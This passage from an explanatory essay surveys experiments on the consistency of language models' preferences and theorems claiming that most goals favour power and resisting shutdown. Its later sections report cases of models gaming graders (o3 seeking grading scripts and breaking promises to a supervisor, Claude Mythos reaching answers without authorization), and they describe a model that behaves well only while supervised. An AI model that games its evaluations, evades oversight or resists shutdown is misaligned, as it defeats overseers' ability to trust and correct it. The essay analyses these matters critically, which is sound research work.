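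Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them and concentrated on outcomes with similar estimated utilities. They then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability that the language model chooses x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x has a mean of 1.2, y has a mean of 0.4 and both have a variance of 0.32, the fraction is 0.8/0.8 = 1, and the language model should choose x about 84 percent of the time. The researchers look for the means and variances that best match the observed shares, and test them on choices they left out of the fitting.

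Under this model an agent can choose x today and y tomorrow, which the axioms allow only if the agent is indifferent between them. But the means still rank all the outcomes in a single order, so one can ask whether that order satisfies the axioms.

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models and compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Models with higher scores were more decisive, utilities fitted to some of their choices predicted the rest better, and they had fewer circular preferences. In the largest models, under 1 percent of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, whereas random choices would produce cycles in 25 percent.

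The researchers also had models compare gambles with other outcomes. If receiving $100 has a fitted utility of 1 and receiving nothing has −1, an even gamble between them should have a utility of 0. The average gap between the gambles' fitted and expected utilities shrank as models became more capable. It also shrank for events whose probabilities the models had to estimate themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should be the probability-weighted average of the utilities of each possible Democratic candidate winning. This supports the theorem's conditions more directly than a lack of cycles does, because an agent can rank outcomes consistently and still handle probabilities badly.

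*Utility Engineering* covered models from 2023 and 2024. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting on seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 percent for each model and kind of outcome, so the basic finding replicates. But the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behavior, which matters because money pumps exploit what an agent does. *Utility Engineering* had also found a looser connection when it asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 percent of the time.

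### The missing answer

These experiments reveal the least about completeness. Mazeika and colleagues treat greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an agent can have complete preferences and still be indifferent between many things. Preferential gaps do violate completeness, but neither of the two permitted answers, "A" and "B", can express a gap.

Models often give neutral answers when they are allowed to. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead of choosing an option. When asked for stated preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model. A "depends" doesn't always indicate a gap in a model's preferences. Someone asked whether honesty matters more than loyalty could say that it depends and still be able to rank any two specific cases.

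Forcing a choice can also produce alarming preferences. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from their fitted utilities that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that GPT-4o valued lives equally across countries when it compared them on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, but ranked countries when the scale had four points and no midpoint. GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities also became much weaker when a critic rephrased the original question, and Mazeika later said that letting models reason first brings the exchange rates much closer to one life for one life.

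Mazeika and colleagues looked for signs of indifference in the forced choices. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" regardless of which one was option A. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. The researchers concluded that models use a constant "A" or "B" to express indifference. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, which made the utilities fit much better for many models.

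The better fit is good evidence that GPT-4o has no preference between $3,000 and the car, but it doesn't distinguish indifference from a gap in its preferences. As with the jobs in Lisbon and Oslo, changing the amount of money slightly would help to tell them apart. If GPT-4o still answers "A" in both orders at $2,500 and at $3,500, that suggests a gap.

### Rankings that appear only on average

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested transitivity without averaging. The researchers gave five models pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, such as loyalty, fairness or not causing physical harm, and asked which violation was worse. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output. Each set of choices compared seven principles at one of six levels of severity, with the pairs in one of two orders,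 which gave 12 sets per model and 60 in all.

In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking fitted the choices, meaning that for every pair the model gave the worse-ranked violation a probability of at least one half. Only 8 sets fitted a ranking when that threshold was raised to 90 percent. The choices in 13 sets were consistent with a model drawing on several rankings at random. No model fitted a single ranking in all 12 of its sets, although GPT-5.2 did in 10. Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or the cycles, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

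When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the averages gave four of the five models a clean ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of these four models, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. A made-up example with two sets of choices among X, Y and Z shows how this can happen.

| Choice | First set | Second set | Average |
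|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Y over Z | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| X over Z | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first set, the model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. In the second, it prefers X to Z, Z to Y and Y to X. Both sets form cycles, but their averages rank X above Y and Y above Z. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the order of the options, which may partly explain their low rate of cycles.

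Still, 36 of 60 is far more than chance would produce. Seven principles form 21 pairs, and if coin tosses decided each pair, only about one set in 400 would fit a ranking. The test is also strict, because one reversed pair can be enough to make a set fail. Seven principles form 35 triples, so if 1 percent of triples formed cycles, up to 35 percent of sets could fail. The actual failure rate of 40 percent could therefore come from a cycle rate only slightly above the one in *Utility Engineering*. The effect of reversing the stories is more troubling, because their order has no moral relevance. All five models answered without reasoning first, and reasoning might reduce the effect.

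Consistency is even harder when a model has to give amounts. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various things. Someone who would pay $40 for a lamp and $25 for a clock should be indifferent between keeping the lamp and swapping it for the clock plus $15. The models' answers departed so far from such relations that no single utility function could faithfully summarize them. The models made these judgments on a person's behalf, but developers already build agents that estimate a utility function from such judgments and use it to choose actions.

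### Testing the axioms under instructions

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) devised tests for all four axioms in *Sparks of Rationality*. To test completeness, they asked the model each question with the options in both orders and told it to answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent". They counted a violation if the choice changed with the order or if the model gave an answer such as "incomparable". This is closer to the axiom than a forced choice, because it permits indifference. But a model could say that two options were incomparable only by disobeying the instructions, so a model that follows instructions well may appear to have more complete preferences than it does.

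In the tests of continuity and independence, they told the model to maximize its monetary gain. The continuity test offered a choice between $20 for certain and a gamble that gave $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. As p rose from 0 to 1, a consistent model should switch to the gamble once and not switch back. The gamble is worth 10 + 20p dollars on average, so a model can pass by calculating this average and following the instruction, which means switching when p exceeds one half. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that continuity places no constraint on preferences over a finite collection of options, so a test like this one can detect erratic switching but not a violation of the axiom.

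The instruction matters even more for independence. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, yet prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. These people violate independence, because the second pair of options is the first pair with a 75 percent chance of getting nothing added to each. A model that follows an instruction to maximize money will choose the $4,000 gamble both times, because its expected value is higher ($3,200 against $3,000, then $800 against $750). The instruction supplies the utility function, so the test measures whether the model can act on it. One sample question in *Sparks of Rationality* requires even less. It offers a choice between a 67 percent chance of $30 and a 67 percent chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Anyone who likes money will choose the first, whether or not they obey independence.

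Models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often than models that did not. For continuity and independence, this means they were better at acting as expected-value maximizers when asked to. This ability is useful in an agent, but it doesn't show what they would prefer without that request.

Tak and colleagues' other experiments, which gave no such goal, are more informative about that. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, it switched from a sure sum to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became higher. The same model stated lower prices for selling an object than for buying it. A trader could use it as a money pump by buying the object at the model's selling price and selling it back at the higher buying price. It also isn't always clear that an answer expresses a preference. When offered $20 or $30, the related Qwen3-8B reasoned at length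 that an AI has no preferences and should answer "Indifferent", but then answered "B".

### Firm preferences and close calls

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with one letter and without reasoning. Every model favored a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk whenever one was available. The models' preferences were transitive in 85.7 to 100 percent of the relevant triples, with Claude 4.5 Haiku lowest.

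But when the researchers offered the same portfolio as both A and B, most models strongly favored one letter. To find out when this bias decides a choice, Buchanan and Foster swapped the two options and counted how often a model stuck with the same position. Across seven open models this never happened when one portfolio was better on both counts. It happened 14 percent of the time when a higher return came with higher risk, and 42 percent of the time when the two portfolios were about equally good by the model's own estimated utility. Inconsistency of this kind costs little per trade, because it occurs where the options are nearly equal in value. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse also changed the odds between the first two. (Economists call this a failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a different condition from the independence axiom of expected utility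 theory.)

Buchanan and Foster then estimated each model's attitude to risk. With expected return μ and standard deviation σ in percent, they assumed that a portfolio's value is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a larger β means a stronger aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk-averse. The researchers repeated the exercise on the open models with the same portfolios but different prompts, and the table gives β for four of them.

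| Model | Original prompt | Compact list | Reworded sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

Gemma's attitude to risk hardly depends on the prompt, but Llama's does. With the original prompt, Llama's β gives a value of about 5.4 to a portfolio with a return of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 15 percent, and about −0.5 to one with a return of 12 percent and a standard deviation of 35 percent, so Llama should prefer the safer one. With the compact list, the values are about 7.9 and 11.7, so it should prefer the riskier one. So describing Llama's choices takes a different utility function for each prompt.

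### What a finite set of choices can establish

No experiment can offer a model every possible choice. Andrews, an economist at MIT, recommends tests that economists developed for finite records of purchases. Suppose an AI agent shops on two days, with $12 to spend each day.

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 5 loaves |
| Second | $2 | $1 | 5 apples, 2 loaves |

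On the first day, the second day's basket would have cost 5 × $1 + 2 × $2 = $9. The agent could have afforded that basket with $3 to spare, so the agent seems to prefer the first. On the second day, the first day's basket would also have cost $9, so the agent seems to prefer the second. If more food is better, no utility function fits both choices.

The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference*, or GARP, rules out such patterns. One basket is revealed preferred to another if the agent bought the first when it could have afforded the second, or if a chain of such purchases connects them. If basket x is revealed preferred to basket y, GARP requires that x cost at least as much as y when the agent bought y. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if they are all consistent with maximizing one utility function that is continuous, concave and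 increasing in the amount of each good.

Afriat also proposed the *Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (CCEI), which measures how badly a set of choices violates GARP. Suppose a basket counts as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the agent spent. The CCEI is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, each rejected basket cost 9/12 of the money spent, so the CCEI is 0.75. Choices that satisfy GARP have a CCEI of 1, but choices with a CCEI of 1 can still violate GARP when a rejected basket would have cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Andrews proves that choosing prices at random avoids this problem, as long as the agent spends its whole budget each time.

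In 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 had an average CCEI above 0.997 in choices about risk, time, food and sharing with others, higher than the averages for human subjects in comparable experiments. Andrews notes that these choices involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, so there were few opportunities for the model's choices to be inconsistent.

If a model's choices pass a GARP test, at least one utility function fits them. Usually many do, and they can predict different choices in cases the experimenter didn't test. An agent that spent its whole budget on the same item every day would pass, even if that item were poison. Andrews warns that coherence is not enough for good behavior, and recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that a model should choose consistently across different roles.

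### Variation between runs

A fitted utility treats differences between repeated answers as noise around a stable preference. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) treats them as a quantity to measure. It splits the errors that a model makes on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is consistent error in one direction, and variance is inconsistency between runs. If the right answer is 10 and a model always answers 14, the squared error is 16, all of it from bias. If the model answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half, the average squared error is still 16, but all of it comes from variance because the answers average 10. The paper calls the share of error due to variance *error-incoherence*. When failures are mostly bias, the model looks like it is pursuing a wrong goal, while failures that are mostly variance look more like industrial accidents.

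In a synthetic environment, variance came to dominate the error as models grew. This fits the idea behind the paper's title, that more intelligent entities are less well described as pursuing a single goal. But error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If squared bias falls from 16 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, error-incoherence rises from 20 to 67 percent, although the larger model is more consistent and more accurate.

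An agent has more chances to choose inconsistently in a long task. If it settles a trade-off the same way 98 percent of the time and its lapses are independent, it has only about a 13 percent chance of doing so 100 times in a row. The fitted utilities could therefore predict its individual choices very well but predict little about how a long project turns out.

### Model, persona or conversation

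The representation theorem concerns a single set of preferences, so anyone who applies it to a language model has to decide whose preferences they are. They could belong to the trained model with its fixed parameters, a persona the model adopts, or the model within one conversation.

The trained model is a poor candidate for having the preferences the theorems describe, because a prompt can change its preferences. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act as though it felt mild fear, it never gambled, although it otherwise gambled whenever gambling had the higher expected value.

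A model's default persona comes closer to having the preferences the theorems describe. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same across seven languages, different phrasings of the question, and long software logs placed before it. When a default persona answers short questions, its preferences are approximately transitive and approximately follow the expected-utility rule for combining utilities with probabilities. Both properties hold best when the options differ a lot. Whether the preferences are complete remains open, since almost none of the tests let a model report that it can't rank two options. Choosing a narrower persona doesn't necessarily make preferences more consistent. Andrews cites a result by Wen (2025) that assigning roles such as "biotechnology expert" made models violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) substantially more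 often.

Money pumps usually take place within one conversation, where the model has its earlier trades in its context. Buchanan and Foster put each question in a separate session, which keeps answers from influencing one another. But a model whose choices form a cycle across separate sessions may detect the cycle when all the trades are in its context. Separate sessions also can't show whether a model follows Thornley's rule of never accepting something worse than an option it has turned down. Even if each conversation is consistent, a company that runs thousands of copies could lose money to inconsistency between them.

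Language models tend to follow the axioms more closely when they are more capable or reason before answering, but not consistently. More capable models had fewer preference cycles in *Utility Engineering*, and reasoning improved compliance with the axioms in *Sparks of Rationality*. However, when Buchanan and Foster had four small models explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio, position bias grew in all four. The larger of their two Llama models was also more sensitive to irrelevant options.

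Training can also make a model more coherent, though not necessarily in every respect. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned the smaller Llama towards a utility function with a chosen β, and penalized it for cycles and for favoring one position. With a target of 0.0045, its choices among new portfolios implied a β of 0.0046, and with a target of 0.0001 they implied 0.00009. Both versions treated identical portfolios almost equally. The version with the lower target also had no cycles and reacted less to irrelevant options than the original model. But the version with the higher target reacted more to irrelevant options than the original, and about 4 percent of its relevant triples formed cycles, up from under 1 percent.

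## Theorems that most goals favor power

An agent with perfectly consistent preferences can still have almost any goal. Many people who worry about AI think a machine's exact goals matter less than one might expect. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that agents with very different goals have reason to take the same intermediate steps, an idea known as *instrumental convergence*. One machine's goal might be to make paperclips and another's to calculate digits of π, but each will get further if it keeps running, keeps its present goal and acquires more computers. Bostrom combined this idea with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If both ideas are right, we can predict some of what a very capable machine will do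 without knowing its final goal.

Later writers often group these intermediate steps under the word "power". Some critics object that people want power because of their evolutionary history, which machines don't share. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) replies that the argument needs only the premise that power is useful for pursuing objectives, not a premise about human nature. Several researchers have tried to turn that premise into a theorem.

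### Power as room for choice

Before arguing that trained networks need not aim at reward, Alex Turner had studied what agents would do if they maximized it perfectly. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, describe the world as a finite set of states. Each action moves the agent to another state, possibly with some randomness, and each state pays a fixed reward. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts only γ^t as much as one that arrives now, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. For a reward function R, let V*(s) be the largest total that any policy can expect from state s onwards. The power of a state is then

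POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where E is the average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change what it gets there. The factor in front keeps the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can settle in either of two states, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. Power in this sense measures how well placed an agent is to pursue a goal not yet specified.

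The main results compare two actions. Suppose the first leads to a part of the world that contains a copy of everything the second leads to, and perhaps more, and the agent can reach these parts only through these two actions. If we permute any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many permutations make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. A related theorem shows that, for most reward functions, agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time avoid ending up in any one particular state for good. If shutdown is a single state with no way out, most reward functions therefore favor avoiding it. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions favor escaping the nearest ghost, even though few resemble the game's own score.

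The action that leads to more power isn't always the better one, so the claim that most goals favor power isn't true by definition. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one route can lead to three final states and a second route to only two of them. The first route leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour unless the best state is the one the second route can't reach.

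### A case with four end states

A smaller example shows where the numbers come from. An agent can let someone switch it off, or it can stay on and choose any of three end states. Its reward depends only on which of these four states it ends up in. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, whatever its shape, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is optimal with probability 3/4. With n end states, the probability is n/(n + 1).

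Now suppose the developers train the agent to accept being switched off. The rewards of the other three states are still random numbers between 0 and 1, but training has added 0.5 to the reward of being off. The chance that at least one of the three exceeds a given number y is 1 − y³, so staying on is optimal with probability

∫ (1 − y³) dy, from y = 0.5 to y = 1, ≈ 0.27

If training makes being off worth a full point more, the probability of staying on falls to zero. If training instead makes being off worth 0.5 less, that probability rises to about 98 percent.

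The theorem remains true in each of these cases. Of the 24 ways to rank four states, 18 still put something other than "off" first. But training has made some rankings more likely than others, so a count of rankings no longer gives a probability. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad behavior.

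The count also depends on how finely we divide the world into states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and staying out still leads to three, entering Dreamland is optimal with probability 9/12, which reverses the odds. Adding Dreamland probably wouldn't remove the danger, though, because, as Thorstad suggests, a sophisticated agent would value all of its states about equally and treat it much like being switched off. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to the agent's choice. The choice depends on how many of the available futures differ in ways the agent cares about, which we can't count without knowing something about its goals.

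### Procedures that can be retargeted

Trained models are rarely optimal, so a theorem about optimal policies doesn't directly apply to them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. It considers any procedure that chooses an outcome based on parameters, such as a list of rewards. The procedure is *retargetable* from a set of outcomes A to a set B if rearranging its parameters can always turn a choice of A into a choice of B. If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same parameters twice, then at least n times as many arrangements favor B as favor A.

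In their version of Pac-Man, the player can run into a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. If the ghost is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, the player chooses the ghost. If the ghost's value is swapped with the cherry's or the apple's, the player chooses that fruit instead. Each arrangement of values that leads to the ghost therefore has two counterparts that lead to survival.

A procedure that always chooses the ghost is not retargetable, but one that picks randomly among the three outcomes is, because it survives two thirds of the time whatever its parameters are. This random procedure has no goal, so "tends to seek power" in the paper's title can describe a system that merely ends up in the larger set of outcomes more often.

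Turner and Tadepalli's more interesting claim is that better training methods will be more retargetable. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early deep learning algorithm called DQN explored too poorly to leave the first room under any of the rewards they considered. Suppose a better algorithm can explore four rooms, with a key in the first and a sword in a later one. The agent can stay in the first room if the key is worth more than the sword, but swapping their values makes it leave to get the sword. Companies want training methods that can teach many different tasks, so they have a reason to build retargetable ones.

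That is a good reason to expect more capable systems to take up options that weaker ones never discover. But a developer who can retarget an agent to stay on by changing its rewards can also retarget it to accept shutdown by giving that outcome the highest reward. The theorem counts the possible reward settings and doesn't show which one a developer will choose. The goal a network learns can also differ from the reward the developer sets. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), limits its prediction to policies that optimize the reward function used to train them, and Turner's later work gives reasons to doubt that trained networks do this.

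### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to close this gap. They let the learned goal differ from the training reward, and ask which goals training has failed to rule out. Their argument has five steps:

1. During training, the agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function.
2. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the agent's actions were optimal in all the states it visited in training.
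3. After training, the agent arrives in a new state. One action shuts it down. The others lead to states that it never saw in training, including some that it can return to again and again.
4. Since training never involved these states, their rewards can change places without making the goal incompatible with training. Take a compatible goal that favors shutdown, and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can revisit. The new goal favors staying on.
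5. If there are n states of this kind, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown. With three, the share is 3/4.

The proof relies on the agent receiving the shutdown state's reward only once, while it can collect rewards from other states repeatedly. This makes shutdown much less attractive than in the example with four end states. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent can stay in any of three states forever, collecting ten times that state's reward in total. If all four rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown is optimal only when its reward is more than ten times the largest of the other three, which happens about once in 4,000 cases. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. If every state except shutdown had a negative reward, the agent would do best to shut down at once.

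They explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that the number of states is finite, that γ is high, and that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it knew in training. The least plausible assumption is that the agent's goal is a random draw from the compatible set. Their own example, the coin-collecting agent described earlier, counts against it. That agent kept running right when the coin was elsewhere, extending a pattern from its training to new levels. It would have had no particular reason to do this if its goal had assigned random values to unfamiliar states. Researchers have to study a model to find out whether its learned patterns make it accept or resist shutdown.

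The proof also assumes that shutdown is absent from training. If training has shaped what a model does when someone could shut it down, a goal that fits the training may no longer fit it once the value of shutdown is changed. Developers can include such situations in training on purpose.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that models could come to seek power without assuming that their goals are random. A model with broad goals its developers didn't intend would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalize bad behavior. This would earn it high reward, which would reinforce the goals behind its good behavior. Once the model noticed that training was over, it would seek power more directly. This account fits reinforcement learning better than a random draw of goals does, but it assumes that the model already has such goals, which researchers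 would have to establish separately.

### From useful to worth pursuing

Thorstad (2024) points out in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that, even if power is useful for most goals, the argument for catastrophe requires two further claims: that agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which can seek power without destroying every competitor.

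The theorems establish which option is better for most goals, but not how much an agent would give up to get it. In the example with four end states, each with a random reward between 0 and 1, the agent prefers to stay on 75 percent of the time, but often only slightly. If resisting shutdown reduces its reward by 0.5, resistance is worthwhile only about 27 percent of the time. (The calculation is the same as for training that adds 0.5 to the value of being off.) If resistance reduces its reward by 1 or more, it is never worthwhile.

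Thorstad also doubts that permutations show how a real agent might have turned out. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a person who prefers robbery, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have become that person. With blackmail and murder added to the list, more permutations favor a crime, but Thorstad is no more likely to commit one. Likewise, developers choose a model's training with some care, and the model may learn a good deal about morality from it.

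As evidence, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This counts against the old picture of a machine that takes a badly worded instruction literally because it doesn't understand what people want. The answer is weaker evidence about what a model would do, since describing the right action is easier than taking it when another action earns more reward. The late snapshot of OpenAI's o3 discussed earlier usually broke its promise to a supervisor when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task.

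### Agents with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the advocates' assumption of random goals and imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. In a single decision between any two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. The odds change when some actions lead to further choices. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and so on for many days, she will probably wait, because the best of all the later prizes is likely to be better than today's.

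Gallow finds two other tendencies. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, and in many decisions she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the idea behind this last tendency, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.)

None of these tendencies amounts to a desire to survive. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Sia may care about which choices she makes as well as how things turn out, so she might happen to want any plan for playing the game. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin with a round of roulette, so Sia is much more likely to play if she picks a plan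 at the start and sticks to it.

One critic replied that Gallow's models contain no action that resembles acquiring resources, so they can't show that random desires don't favor it. The objection is fair, because having money often gives an agent more choices later. But Gallow also distinguishes having something from pursuing it. A billion dollars would help him achieve many ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and would probably fail. A drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that such drawbacks would be trivial for a superintelligence means assuming something about its desires, which are supposed to be unknown.

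### How far a ranking by power can go

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea against Gallow and Thorstad. He considers an expected-utility maximizer whose goals are unknown. He assumes that every permutation of its utilities is equally likely, that no utility function is impossible, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He describes the agent's position by its *lotteries*, the probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about.

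If one position offers all the lotteries of another and some more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the larger one. If the larger position also lets the agent take any lottery in the smaller one and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other, the agent will choose the larger position with probability 1, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. Extra money or computing power might have this effect if it improved the chance of success at every possible goal.

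Real choices usually open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which one an agent with unknown goals will probably choose. His proof works for any number of outcomes from three upwards. With four, the agent chooses between two positions:

- In the first, it can eliminate one outcome, and each of the other three then has a probability of 1/3.
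- In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, and each of the others then has a probability of 1/6.

The table gives the highest expected utility that two kinds of agent can get from each position.

| Agent | Eliminate one outcome | Favor one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

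An agent that is easy to please prefers a position that protects it from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers a position with a better chance of the best outcome. Neither position gives more power to both agents, so we need to know which kind of agent training tends to produce.

This limitation matters less if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent that maximizes expected utility would find such power attractive, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt would require giving up too much. Tarsney contrasts this with a world in which many agents limit one another's power, so that even the strongest can't hope for absolute power and trying to get it is risky. Whether instrumental convergence predicts much about AI therefore depends partly on how much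 more powerful than everyone else a single system could become.

Tarsney adds that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. This is a good reply to anyone who demands near certainty. But the probability still needs to be justified, and Tarsney says he hasn't argued that the goals of real AI systems will be anything close to random.

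### Options, resources and control over people

In the theorems, power means having many reachable states or lotteries. In warnings about AI, it usually means having resources, such as money, energy and computers, or control over people. Each step from one sense to the next needs its own argument.

Resources often increase the number of states an agent can reach. But acquiring them takes time, and an agent with a small task and a near deadline may have no use for them. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal policies with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

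It is harder to conclude that an agent seeking power would seek control over people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who would all accept whatever any one of them suggested. Each has absolute power in Tarsney's sense, because each can bring about any order, yet none of them is taking anything away from the others. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way. That may well describe people and a badly aligned AI system, but it is an assumption about their goals. Gallow adds that getting rid of people could leave an agent with fewer choices, since other agents tend to give it new decisions to make. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand when agents that seek power in their sense tend to disempower others.

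### Trained models that take more than they need

Some trained agents have acquired things their developers didn't ask for. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In levels with plenty of keys, it gathered keys and ignored the chests. Training had made collecting keys a goal in its own right. This isn't an example of instrumental convergence, though it looks like hoarding resources, because keys are useful only for opening chests.

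Højmark and colleagues reported two cases that come closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom described, in which o3 searched for grading scripts and Claude Mythos accessed a task's answers without authorization. Both models sought something useful that nobody had offered them. But the answers to a test are useful for little besides doing well on that test. The task and the training are enough to explain why the models sought them, without any claim about what most goals would favor.

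The same question arises when a model resists being shut down. If it resists only when shutdown would interrupt a task someone told it to finish, the instruction probably explains the resistance. If it also resists when it has no unfinished task, it may have learned a more general preference for staying on, or it may be imitating machines in the stories it has read. Neither result would confirm a theorem about most goals, because a single model has only one training history. A direct test would be to train many agents with different rewards, put them all in the same unfamiliar situation, and count how many choose the action that keeps more options open, though the count would still depend on which rewards the experimenters picked.

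## Optimization measured in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring how strongly something has steered events in a preferred direction by counting outcomes, rather than counting goals as in the theorems about power. Researchers at OpenAI later used a related measure to predict how language models would perform under increasingly strong selection, and the prediction held for levels of selection they had not yet tested when they made it.

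### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

The definition in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) needs a set of possible outcomes, a ranking of them, and a *base measure*, which gives each outcome's probability in the absence of optimization. If a process reaches outcome x, its *optimization power* is

bits = −log₂(share of outcomes ranked at least as high as x)

where the base measure determines the share. Suppose a warehouse has 1,024 shelves, a parcel left to chance is equally likely to land on any of them, and the owner wants parcels as near the door as possible. A robot that puts a parcel on the nearest shelf scores 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The fourth-nearest shelf would score 8. The table shows how the score for the nearest shelf changes when something other than the robot changes.

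| Situation | Share at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| A second room adds 1,024 equally likely shelves, all farther away | 1/2,048 | 11 |
| The owner cares only whether the parcel is on one of the 32 nearest shelves | 1/32 | 5 |
| A ramp carries half of all unattended parcels to the nearest shelf | 1/2 | 1 |
| The owner wants parcels as far from the door as possible | 1 | 0 |

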